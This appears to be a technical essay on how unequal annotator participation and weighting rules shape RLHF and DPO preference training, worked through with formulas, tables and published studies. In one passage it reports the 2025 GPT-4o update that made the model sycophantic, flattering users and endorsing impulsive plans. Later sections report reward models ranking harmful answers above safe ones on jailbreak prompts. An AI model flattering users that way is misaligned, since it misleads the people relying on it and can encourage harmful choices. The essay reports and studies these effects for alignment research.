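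Many products also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users who click them judge one response without seeing an alternative, but the same question of weighting applies. A user's number of clicks depends on how often they use the product and what share of answers they rate. Suppose 100 people each receive 50 answers a week, 900 others each receive 2, and everyone rates the same share of their answers. The 100 heavy users would supply 74% of the clicks, and the effective number of users would be 182 out of 1,000. If the heavy users rated twice as large a share as the others, they would supply 85% of the clicks.

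In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, making it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

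The case shows that product feedback can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer does not want, but not that heavy users were responsible. If most people tend to reward agreement, giving every user equal weight would not fix the problem. Equal weighting would have helped only if heavy users rewarded agreement more than others did, and OpenAI's account has no breakdown by user to show whether they did.

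Some developers use signals that don't require ratings. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it repeatedly retrained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted or rejected the model's suggestions. Someone who programs all day receives far more suggestions than someone who opens the editor once a week, and so produces far more training data. Because the amount of data from each person closely tracks how much they use the product, it may suit a company that wants to improve the average suggestion, but it represents the average programmer poorly.

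A developer could limit such differences by capping the number of signals from each user or by giving less weight to each signal from a heavy user. OpenAI reported a cap for InstructGPT of 200 prompts per customer account, but that cap did not apply to the contractors' choices. OpenAI mentioned no cap or weight for individual users in its description of the GPT-4o update. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues treated all comparisons as "of equal weight", meaning that they ignored how strongly a worker preferred one response. Counting every comparison equally is also volume weighting.

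### Pay and selection

How a company pays its annotators can affect how much each of them does. Anthropic had a group of about 30 preferred workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from the freelance site Upwork. It paid the MTurk workers per task and the Upwork workers by the hour. In a typical week, the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons, or about four to six times as many per person as the Upwork workers.

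Bai and colleagues say that the MTurk workers tended to opt in to more work and that pay by task encouraged them to finish conversations quickly. The company did not assign people to a form of pay at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who uses each site. But the incentive is clear from the rates for red teaming. MTurk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so someone who worked twice as fast earned twice as much per hour. Upwork workers received $20 an hour regardless of speed.

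Researchers can add to the inequality when they decide whom to keep. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic assessed only their most prolific crowdworkers, chose those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and regularly sent them high-priority tasks. People who had already done a lot of work therefore had the best chance of being offered more. The team selected workers this way because it conjectured that people who write well and discuss interesting subjects would also be better judges of responses. It found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

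Staying on a project for a long time also changes what people contribute. Anthropic discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues suspected that experienced workers had moved on to more esoteric conversations. If so, the busiest annotators would differ from the others in what they asked as well as how much they did.

The people who stay may also differ from those who leave. In the image study, about 10% of the workers were still active in the final week, and the long-term workers were more likely to be older and female than the workforce as a whole. The demographics of all participants in a project can therefore differ from those of the people who produced most of its data.

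### Enthusiasm, language and free time

Projects can motivate volunteers without paying them. OpenAssistant gave points for completed tasks and displayed daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Volunteers with more points also reached higher levels, which marked them as veterans. A reply could earn many more points if other users ranked it highly. This system rewarded people for doing more and for writing replies that other volunteers liked, though many of the rankings may have come from the same power users.

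Publicity affected who joined OpenAssistant. The project began in the English-speaking open-source community, and English was the most common language in the dataset. Spanish came second because prominent figures in the Spanish machine learning community had promoted the project. The number of messages in each language reflected where the project found volunteers, not how many people worldwide would use a chatbot in that language.

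In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The organisers recruited respondents through the project's chat server and expected active contributors to be more likely to answer. The survey may therefore describe the people who supplied most of the data better than it describes all 13,500 volunteers, but nobody can check this without survey answers linked to how much each respondent contributed.

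Stanford's textbook gives further reasons in its example of the conference assistant. Senior reviewers often have more flexible schedules, and native English speakers can write a review more quickly. Reviewers with caring responsibilities have less time, as do junior academics with heavy teaching loads. An assistant that learns more from people who write long, prompt reviews will learn less from reviewers who have little time or aren't native English speakers.

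The textbook calls the underlying difficulty the inversion problem. Let $B$ be what a person does, $M$ what the person knows and prefers, and $C$ the person's circumstances. Then in general

$$P(B \mid M, C) \neq P(B \mid M)$$

People with the same knowledge and preferences behave differently when their circumstances differ, so their behaviour alone does not reveal what they think. The textbook compares a professor with a light teaching load, who writes reviews of 800 words, with a postdoctoral researcher who works 60 hours a week and writes 400 words at midnight. The shorter review may be just as expert. A developer who treats length as a sign of quality would learn mostly from the professor.

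A person may supply 500 comparisons because they care about how the model behaves, because they need the money or because they have a free month. Only the first gives any reason to think that the person's preferences deserve more influence, but volume weighting gives them the same influence in all three cases. Circumstances can also affect which responses people choose. Someone judging late at night may prefer a short answer that they would find too brief in the morning.

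### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can use active querying instead of waiting for people to volunteer choices. An algorithm selects the next question, and sometimes the next person, based on how informative the answer is likely to be. This usually means asking questions where the model's predictions are least certain. Active querying saves money, but it can make volumes unequal even if every annotator is willing to do the same amount of work.

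Stanford warns that this approach can neglect minorities, because the model may be most uncertain about large groups with complicated preferences. The opposite can also happen, because a model should be uncertain about a group it has seen little data from, and an algorithm that looks for uncertainty would then ask that group's members more questions. The outcome depends on how the algorithm measures uncertainty and on whether it can choose people as well as questions. If it can only choose among the people who are logged in, it will mostly ask those who log in often.

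The textbook's alternative is to set a minimum number of questions for each group and use active querying only within the groups. This can require more questions to reach the same overall accuracy.

### The feedback-loop model

Unequal participation could also feed on itself. If a model serves some people better, they may use it more and supply more data, which improves it further for them. Stanford describes this with a simple model of two groups. Let $a_t$ be the quality of the assistant for a group in round $t$, and $q_t$ the amount of data from that group. In the next round, the amount of data is proportional to the current quality, and the new quality depends on the new data:

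$$q_{t+1} \propto a_t, \qquad a_{t+1} = f(q_{t+1})$$

Suppose $f(q) = q^c$, where the exponent $c$ is the same for both groups. Let $R_t$ be the quality for the better-served group divided by the quality for the other. Each round raises this ratio to the power $c$, so after $T$ rounds

$$R_T = R_0^{\,c^T}$$

Stanford uses an exponent of 1.2 and a starting ratio of 1.1, a 10% lead. After 15 rounds, the ratio would be 1.1 to the power $1.2^{15}$ (about 15.4), which makes the assistant about 4.3 times as good for one group as for the other. If the groups began at the same size, the better-served one would supply 81% of the data in the following round.

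According to Stanford's slides, the 10% lead becomes 40% after 15 rounds, which does not match the formula. With an exponent of 1.2, the lead passes 40% after seven rounds, and reaching about 40% after 15 would require an exponent of about 1.09. Elsewhere the textbook describes a 10% sampling bias that becomes a 40% performance gap after a single cycle, but one round of the formula increases a 10% lead only to 12%. The slides' figure may come from a simulation reported in the textbook, in which the difference grows to 30–40%.

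The exponent determines whether the lead grows at all, as the following ratios show.

| Exponent | Start | After 1 round | After 7 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.003 |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 4.34 |

With an exponent above 1, doubling the data more than doubles the quality. At 1.2, it multiplies quality by 2.3. Evidence from real preference models suggests that extra data usually helps less than this. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If quality for a group follows this pattern, the exponent is below 1 once the group has supplied a reasonable amount of data, and Stanford's model predicts that the lead will shrink.

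A lead could still grow if people react strongly to small differences in quality. Stanford assumes that data rises in proportion to quality, but users might abandon a product that is only slightly worse for them. If the amount of data grew with the cube of quality, and quality grew with the square root of the data, the combined exponent would be 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is above 1, so the lead would grow. Whether the gap widens depends on both how users respond and how models learn.

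Another assumption in the model is that a group benefits only from its own data. In practice, a senior reviewer's comparisons may also improve the assistant for junior reviewers, which would slow any divergence. The loop applies mainly to people who supply data because they use the product. A paid annotator's volume depends on the contract, and an annotator who dislikes the assistant's answers may keep rating them for as long as the work pays.

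The equations show how a small difference could grow, but they aren't evidence that this has happened in any real system. To find out, a developer would need to record how much data each group supplies and how well the model serves that group over several rounds of training.

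## What a model learns from an uneven dataset

Training turns the share of comparisons that a response wins into a reward, so the rule for weighting annotators affects the reward. A short calculation for a single prompt with two responses gives the size of the effect.

### One prompt and two responses

Let $P$ be the share of comparisons that favour A after weighting, and let $d$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will win with probability $\sigma(d)$ and B with probability $1-\sigma(d)$. The average preference loss and its slope are therefore

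$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -P\log\sigma(d) - (1-P)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}'(d) = \sigma(d) - P$$

While the predicted chance of A is below its actual share, the slope is negative and raising $d$ lowers the loss. Once the predicted chance is above the share, raising $d$ further increases the loss. The minimum is where the two are equal, which gives

$$d = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The reward difference is the log-odds of A's share. In the running example, A's share is 0.78 under volume weighting, which gives a reward difference of 1.27, and 0.42 under equal weighting, which gives −0.32. The same 100 choices therefore train the model to prefer A under volume weighting and B under equal weighting.

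DPO has the same minimum, but the policy depends on the reward difference $d$ divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy gives A and B the same probability, the trained policy's odds of A against B are $e^{d/\beta}$.

| Rule | A's share | Reward of A minus reward of B | Policy's chance of A, beta 0.5 | Policy's chance of A, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting | 0.78 | 1.27 | 93% | Over 99.9% |
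| Equal weighting | 0.42 | −0.32 | 34% | 4% |
| Group weighting (30% seniors) | 0.48 | −0.08 | 46% | 31% |

A low beta magnifies the effect of the choice of rule. The shares in the first two rows are 36 percentage points apart, but with a beta of 0.1 the resulting policies are 96 points apart, so one would almost always answer with A and the other with B.

The calculation assumes that the model can fit the share for each pair exactly. Real datasets have only a few choices for any one pair, and the network has to generalise from similar pairs, so a real reward model may be some way off the log-odds that training aims for. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models reflect disagreement. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and on 24% in HelpSteer2, another dataset with several judgments of each pair. The researchers then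 trained reward models on every individual judgment, which should in principle teach the model how divided people were. On new MultiPref pairs where nobody had rejected the majority's choice, the model gave its favoured response a 67% chance of winning on average, and it was about as decisive on pairs that had divided the annotators.

### Shares of the gradient

The Stanford textbook describes a group's influence in terms of the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training makes to the model's parameters at each step. If Group A supplied $n_A$ comparisons and Group B supplied $n_B$, the textbook gives Group A a weight of $n_A/(n_A+n_B)$. This is the correct weight on Group A's average gradient, but it is not Group A's share of the actual effect on the model, because each comparison has less effect as the model comes to fit it.

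Each comparison that A won pushes $d$ up with a force of $1-\sigma(d)$, and each comparison that B won pushes it down with a force of $\sigma(d)$. At the start of training, $\sigma(d)$ is 0.5, so every comparison pushes equally hard. By the end of training under volume weighting, $\sigma(d)$ is 0.78, so each win for A pushes with a force of 0.22 and each win for B with 0.78.

| Point in training | Busy annotator's share of all pushes | Busy annotator's net push | Other four annotators' net push |
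|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 32 towards A | 4 towards B |
| Minimum of the loss | 64% | 9.6 towards A | 9.6 towards B |

The busy annotator supplies 80% of the comparisons but only 64% of the total force at the end of training. Their net push towards A starts at eight times the others' net push towards B, and training settles where the two are equal. Volume determines where that point is. If each comparison is weighted by $1/N_i$, the busy annotator's net push at the start is 0.4 towards A and the others' is 0.8 towards B, so $d$ moves towards B from the first step.

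Weights matter most when annotators disagree about the same prompts or similar ones. Suppose the busy annotator judged only recipes and the other four judged only legal advice. A model that could treat the two subjects separately would learn a 90% preference for A on recipes and a 30% preference for A on legal advice, whatever the weights. A real network uses the same parameters for both, so training on one subject can affect its preferences on the other, but the conflict is weaker than on a shared prompt.

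### Who chooses the prompts

Annotators often write the prompts as well as judging the answers. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a preference dataset into three steps: someone supplies a prompt, a language model usually generates the responses, and a person usually chooses between them. An annotator who contributes a lot can therefore have extra influence over the prompts as well as the judgments. If one person wrote 80% of the prompts and most were about cooking, much of the training would be about cooking, even if that person's judgments were typical.

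Equal weighting reduces the influence of both a busy annotator's prompts and their taste. This may be a disadvantage, since a developer might want to keep the unusual prompts but give the annotator's taste less weight. Having other people judge the same prompts would separate the two influences. Weighting also cannot add subjects that nobody raised.

The second step limits what people can express. Movva and colleagues note that if both responses to every prompt reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the choices contain no information about which values people prefer. They compared PRISM with Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators were all told to hold conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and tended to differ in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse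 values, and these differed more in content. Annotators with identical preferences would therefore have provided different evidence of those preferences in the two datasets, however the developers weighted the annotators.

### More than two responses

With three or more responses, one reward per response usually cannot reproduce every pairwise share, so training has to compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when hidden context is present, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to an alternative, and is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their position on each ballot.

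Their proof assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to appear. Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to other sampling rates and to DPO. In DPO, responses with higher Borda counts have higher values of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the factor by which training has changed each response's probability.

The reason is similar to the one for two responses. Let $D(y')$ be the rate at which response $y'$ appears among the alternatives, and $p(y \succ y')$ the weighted share of comparisons in which $y$ beats $y'$. At the minimum of the loss, every response satisfies

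$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,p(y \succ y')$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. Drawing $y$ itself counts as half a win on both sides. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$ against the same alternatives, and it rises with the reward of $y$. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward.

The response with the highest Borda count may not be the one that benefits people most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of reward when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it gives an average gain of 1.2, but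 a response that does so loses 80% of the comparisons. It would still lose if every customer had one vote.

Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the winner is a response that nobody strongly wants. Three equally common types of annotator compare short, medium and long summaries, with these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
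| Annotators who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotators who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Against the short summary, it wins 73% of the comparisons by people who like long summaries, 73% of those by the third type and 5% of those by people who like short summaries, an average of 50.3%. People who like short summaries would gain 3 units of reward from getting the short summary instead of the medium one, but each of their choices counts the same as a choice by someone who would lose 1 unit.

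The margin in Borda count is tiny, but it can change the policy substantially. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference policy that produces all three lengths equally often, DPO would produce medium summaries 36% of the time, whereas the policy that best trades off average reward against distance from the reference policy would produce them less than 2% of the time.

The ranking can also depend on which alternatives happen to be common. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types of annotator and three responses, here called X, Y and Z:

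| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Chance of beating Z | 57% | 52% | – |

Y has the highest average reward and narrowly beats X. If X and Y share the remaining alternatives equally, DPO ranks Y above X when Z makes up 2% of the alternatives, but X above Y when Z makes up 4%. The order switches at about 3.7%, even though nobody's preferences have changed, because X beats Z more often than Y does and so benefits each time Z appears. Collecting more data at the same sampling rates would not fix this, because the result holds even with unlimited data.

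The Borda counts of X and Y differ by about a tenth of a percentage point or less in both cases, so such reversals might be rare in real data. Shirali and colleagues looked for them in 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how strongly different groups favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer appeared as an alternative. The Borda ranking could change in 306 questions (20%), and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. These percentages may not hold for chatbot responses, because the researchers used a model of choice to convert survey answers into rewards.

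Unequal participation can affect how often each alternative appears in comparisons, as well as the votes. In OpenAssistant, for example, people who wrote many replies helped determine which alternatives were common. Weighting each comparison by $1/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of comparisons annotator $i$ made, can change these rates again. If a busy annotator saw alternative Z unusually often, reducing the weight of that person's comparisons also reduces Z's weight as an opponent.

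### The votes and the counting rule

If all annotators see the same mix of alternatives, the Borda count of a response is a weighted average of each person's own count:

$$B(y) = \sum_i w_i \sum_{y'} D(y')\,p_i(y \succ y')$$

Here $p_i(y \succ y')$ is the probability that annotator $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $w_i$ is that annotator's share of the total weight. As Stanford notes, the Borda count treats voters equally but becomes volume-weighted when some people cast more votes. Equal weighting therefore changes whose votes enter the count, but not the counting rule. In both the summary example and the X, Y and Z example, all annotator types already have equal weight.

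The Borda count measures how high each person ranks a response among the alternatives. If an annotator always picks the response they like better, the count depends only on the share of alternatives they like less than that response, so a very strong preference may not raise it any higher than a slight one. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this also has an advantage, since giving extra influence to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

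The rule can also go against the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting theory and machine learning, lists this among the known failures that preference training inherits from the Borda count. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and everyone judges every pair once. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But B beats C unanimously, so B's Borda count is 0.63 and A's is 0.57. The model would learn to prefer B, even though each person had the same number of votes and most preferred A.

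The three people who want A could change this by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.43 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this incentive to misreport as a weakness of preference training with many annotators, and giving everyone the same weight does not remove it.

### The limits of anonymous data

A developer who wanted to use average reward instead of the Borda count would need to know how strongly people feel, and anonymous comparisons do not contain this information. Consider two populations choosing between A and B. In one, everybody prefers A by 0.07 units of reward and chooses it 51.7% of the time. In the other, 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit and choose it 73% of the time, while 30% prefer B by 4 units and choose A only 2% of the time. A's share in this mixed population is

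$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517$$

The two populations produce the same anonymous records. But A's average reward is 0.07 higher than B's in the uniform population, while B's is 0.5 higher than A's in the mixed one. No method can identify the response with the higher average reward in both populations from these records alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for people who always choose the response they like better, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice.

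A developer with annotator identifiers and enough comparisons from each person could see that some people in the mixed population choose A about 73% of the time and others almost never do. Even pairs of comparisons by the same person are useful. Shirali and colleagues derive a correction to DPO that needs only such pairs to estimate how much people's preferences vary.

They also tested a method that needs much more information, because one person of each type must judge the same pair. The odds that they all choose one response rather than all choosing the other depend on the sum of their reward differences, and dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average. The researchers simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their choices. DPO ranked pairs in the same order as the average reward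 67.4% of the time when trained on anonymous choices, and 71.7% of the time when trained on choices on which all three types agreed. For a separate reward model, the figure rose from 89.6% to 93.9%.

In the simulation, these agreed choices came from having the three types judge each pair repeatedly until they gave the same answer, which would be expensive with real people. Shirali and colleagues also proved that with more than three types, a loss of this general form can reliably produce the best policy only if it ignores every case of disagreement.

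Changing the questions put to annotators could provide more information without identifying anyone. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) addresses datasets where differences between annotators are unobserved. Its subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", which involve three responses instead of two.

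Some datasets record which person made each choice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists PRISM and Chatbot Arena among those that retain user labels, and Community Alignment also has annotator identifiers. These identifiers are enough for equal weighting, because $N_i$ is just a count. Average reward also requires assuming that one person's unit of reward means the same as another's. Identifiers can show that someone chooses consistently, but that consistency may come from careful reading as well as from strong feeling.

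### Changing who supplies the data

The calculations so far show what could happen if annotators differ. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. All groups rated responses from the same set, so differences between groups did not come from rating different topics.

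The researchers used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and combined the results. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs.

| Contrast | Quality measured | Difference in the models' scores | p-value |
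|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

The differences are between three and five percentage points. Training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on liberal or White participants' ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity. The choice of group therefore affected the quality being rated, with no sign of a wider change in the model's behaviour.

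Conservative and Black participants had rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Possibly, training changes the responses less when raters already find most of them satisfactory.

The experiment varied who supplied the ratings, but each participant supplied the same number, so it doesn't show what happens when some people supply more. It also compared extremes, such as ratings only from liberals with ratings only from conservatives. If the effect were proportional to the mix, moving from half liberal ratings to 80% would change the emotional awareness score by about 1.5 percentage points. Differences between individuals could matter more than this, since people within each group often disagreed. The scores came from one language model, which agreed with human experts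 85% of the time. They measure how the outputs changed, but don't show whether women preferred the model trained on women's ratings.

How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to an untrained model, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority's rating and 0.039 when they kept only responses on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating also gives the model more records to learn from, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229 and leaves only one record per response, as taking the majority does.

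Movva and colleagues looked for tastes on which individuals differ. In Community Alignment, the most divisive was whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points. Most annotators strongly preferred bullet points, but the researchers estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. The analysis does not show whether those 18% were unusually active, so the effect of the weighting rule on answer format is unknown.

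### Mixing datasets

Developers often combine preference data from several sources. If they join the files without reweighting them, each source counts in proportion to its number of comparisons, which is volume weighting applied to datasets instead of people. A dataset's size usually reflects the project's budget or the popularity of its website.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets to find which features of a response make people choose it. They trained a small network to identify common differences between paired responses, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much it changed the chance that people chose a response, holding length constant. Jokes and an informal tone made a response more likely to be chosen in some datasets and less likely in others.

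Preferences in the two datasets conflict more sharply over refusals. In HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. In votes from Arena, also called LMArena, refusing the user's request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In the examples where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

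These figures imply that refusals win about 57% of such comparisons in HH-RLHF and 34.5% in LMArena. If the two features describe the same kind of choice, and $h$ is the share of the refusal comparisons that come from HH-RLHF, refusals win a majority in the mixture only if

$$0.57\,h + 0.345\,(1-h) > 0.5$$

This requires $h$ to be above about 0.69. With equal numbers from each source, the combined data would favour answering harmful requests. A developer who added more LMArena votes to improve the model's style could cross this threshold without intending to change how it handles harmful requests.

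A model trained on both sources might not simply average them. If the prompts differ enough, it could learn to refuse prompts like Anthropic's and comply with prompts like LMArena's. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing conflicting datasets may have unexpected effects, but they did not test this by training a model on a mixture.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a related test within HH-RLHF. Annotators had judged about half of its comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, so the two halves favour different answers to harmful requests. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

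| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On jailbreaks, where the two aims conflict directly, the combined model's result is close to 28%, the midpoint of the other two models' results. On ordinary questions about helpfulness, it is much closer to the result of the model trained on helpfulness alone. Mixing the data therefore produced something like an average where the sources disagreed about the same prompts, and did less damage elsewhere.

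Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that output a range of possible rewards for each response. Judging responses by the low end of the range penalises answers whose scores would differ greatly between the two halves of the data. In the best case, this cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%. The method did not require labels showing which half a comparison came from. Agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below that of the ordinary combined model.

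Developers can also correct the choices themselves. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons, choosing those in which a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer. Training on the corrected votes raised a reward model's score on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no significant loss on other tasks. They do not report how many people cast the votes against refusals, so it is unclear whether weighting voters equally would have helped.

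## How the reference policy carries the weighting

The DPO loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so any bias in the reference policy carries over into the trained model. Stanford argues that active people gain influence this way. In its conference-assistant example, developers train the reference policy on all past reviews. People who wrote more reviews supplied more of that data, so the reference policy "implicitly performs volume-weighted aggregation".

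According to the textbook, the most active reviewers are likely to be people who already have advantages. Conferences more often invite senior researchers to review, and editors favour reviewers from prestigious institutions. An assistant trained mostly on their reviews would nudge everyone else towards their style. Reviews would become more alike, and other approaches, such as those of non-Western academic cultures, would become less common. Stanford illustrates this by simulating reviewers' styles, without training a language model on reviews.

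The slides for the chapter "Whose Preferences?" in *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* include a template for recording such decisions. The template's sample entry is DPO with a volume-weighted reference policy, which benefits high-volume annotators and harms low-volume ones.

### The loss and the reference policy

The textbook's claim combines two effects. The loss averages over comparisons, so people who made more comparisons have more influence on the reward. Separately, people who supplied more of the data behind the reference policy have more influence on the model's starting point. The textbook uses the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ both for the comparisons in the loss and for the historical data behind the reference policy, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

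Differences in volume can affect the trained model through the reference policy alone or through the loss alone. Suppose every reviewer judges 20 pairs of draft reviews, but the reference policy was trained on an archive that seniors mostly wrote. Volume then has an effect only through the reference policy. If developers instead start from a general-purpose model that wasn't trained on the archive, and seniors make most of the comparisons, volume has an effect only through the loss.

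### Where reference policies come from

Whose volume the reference policy reflects depends on how developers made it.

| Reference policy | Training data | Whose volume it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Very large amounts of text | People whose writing is common in that text |
| Model fine-tuned on demonstrations | Examples of good answers | People who wrote many examples |
| Model fine-tuned on chosen responses | The winners of comparisons | Annotators who made many comparisons |

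Shirali and colleagues write that the reference policy is often a pretrained language model. If it is a base model, as in an experiment on representative panels described in the section on group weighting, the number of comparisons each annotator made does not affect it. The text used to train a base model has its own inequalities, but weighting annotators cannot correct them.

The conference assistant is fine-tuned on demonstrations, because the past reviews serve as examples. *RbtAct* (2026) is a real system of this type that trains a model to write feedback on papers. Its reference policy is a supervised fine-tuned model. DPO then teaches the model to prefer comments that led authors to act more substantially over comments that authors defended against or deflected. To weight people equally in such a system, developers would first have to decide whether to count the reviewers who wrote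 the comments or the authors who responded.

*RbtAct* also adds a small term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred comment. This term is also an average over comparisons, so people who contribute more comparisons can have more influence through it even if the reference policy is neutral.

The third kind of reference policy comes from the original DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the supervised fine-tuned model that generated the responses, when it is available. When developers do not have that model, as is often the case with public datasets, they recommend fine-tuning a reference policy on the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the missing model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, also note that some developers fine-tune on the preferred responses in the dataset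 they later use for preference training. Each annotator's choices then count twice, in the reference policy and in the loss.

### The two-response solution

For one prompt with two responses, a formula separates the two effects exactly. Let $L$ be the log-odds of A against B under the trained policy and $L_{\text{ref}}$ the log-odds under the reference policy. In DPO, the number inside the logistic function is $\beta(L - L_{\text{ref}})$. The loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A equals its weighted share $P$, so

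$$\sigma\big(\beta(L-L_{\text{ref}})\big) = P \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L = L_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Chen and colleagues prove the same result in terms of odds, where $P$ is the proportion of raters who prefer a response. Here, $P$ is the share after weighting.

Suppose developers follow the advice to fit the reference policy to the chosen responses. In the running example, the reference policy then gives A a probability of 0.78 if they weight by volume and 0.42 if they weight annotators equally. The corresponding log-odds are 1.27 and −0.32. Developers can choose the weights separately for the reference policy and the loss, which gives four combinations:

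| Weights behind the reference policy | Weights in the loss | Chance of A, beta 0.5 | Chance of A, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Volume | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Volume | Equal | 65% | 12% |
| Equal | Volume | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Equal | Equal | 28% | 3% |

With equal weights in the loss and a beta of 0.5, the model still favours A, because the loss contributes −0.32/0.5 = −0.65 to the log-odds and the reference policy contributes 1.27. With a beta of 0.1, the loss contributes −3.23 and the model clearly favours B. The preference switches at a beta of about 0.26, which is 0.32 divided by 1.27.

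Using equal weights only to build the reference policy has much less effect. The loss still favours A, and the reference policy could outweigh it only if beta exceeded 3.9. The textbook's remedy is to build an equally weighted reference policy, but developers who followed it literally would leave the DPO loss unchanged, and the model would still choose A at least 90% of the time at either value of beta in the table.

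When both places have the same weights, the formula simplifies to

$$L = \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

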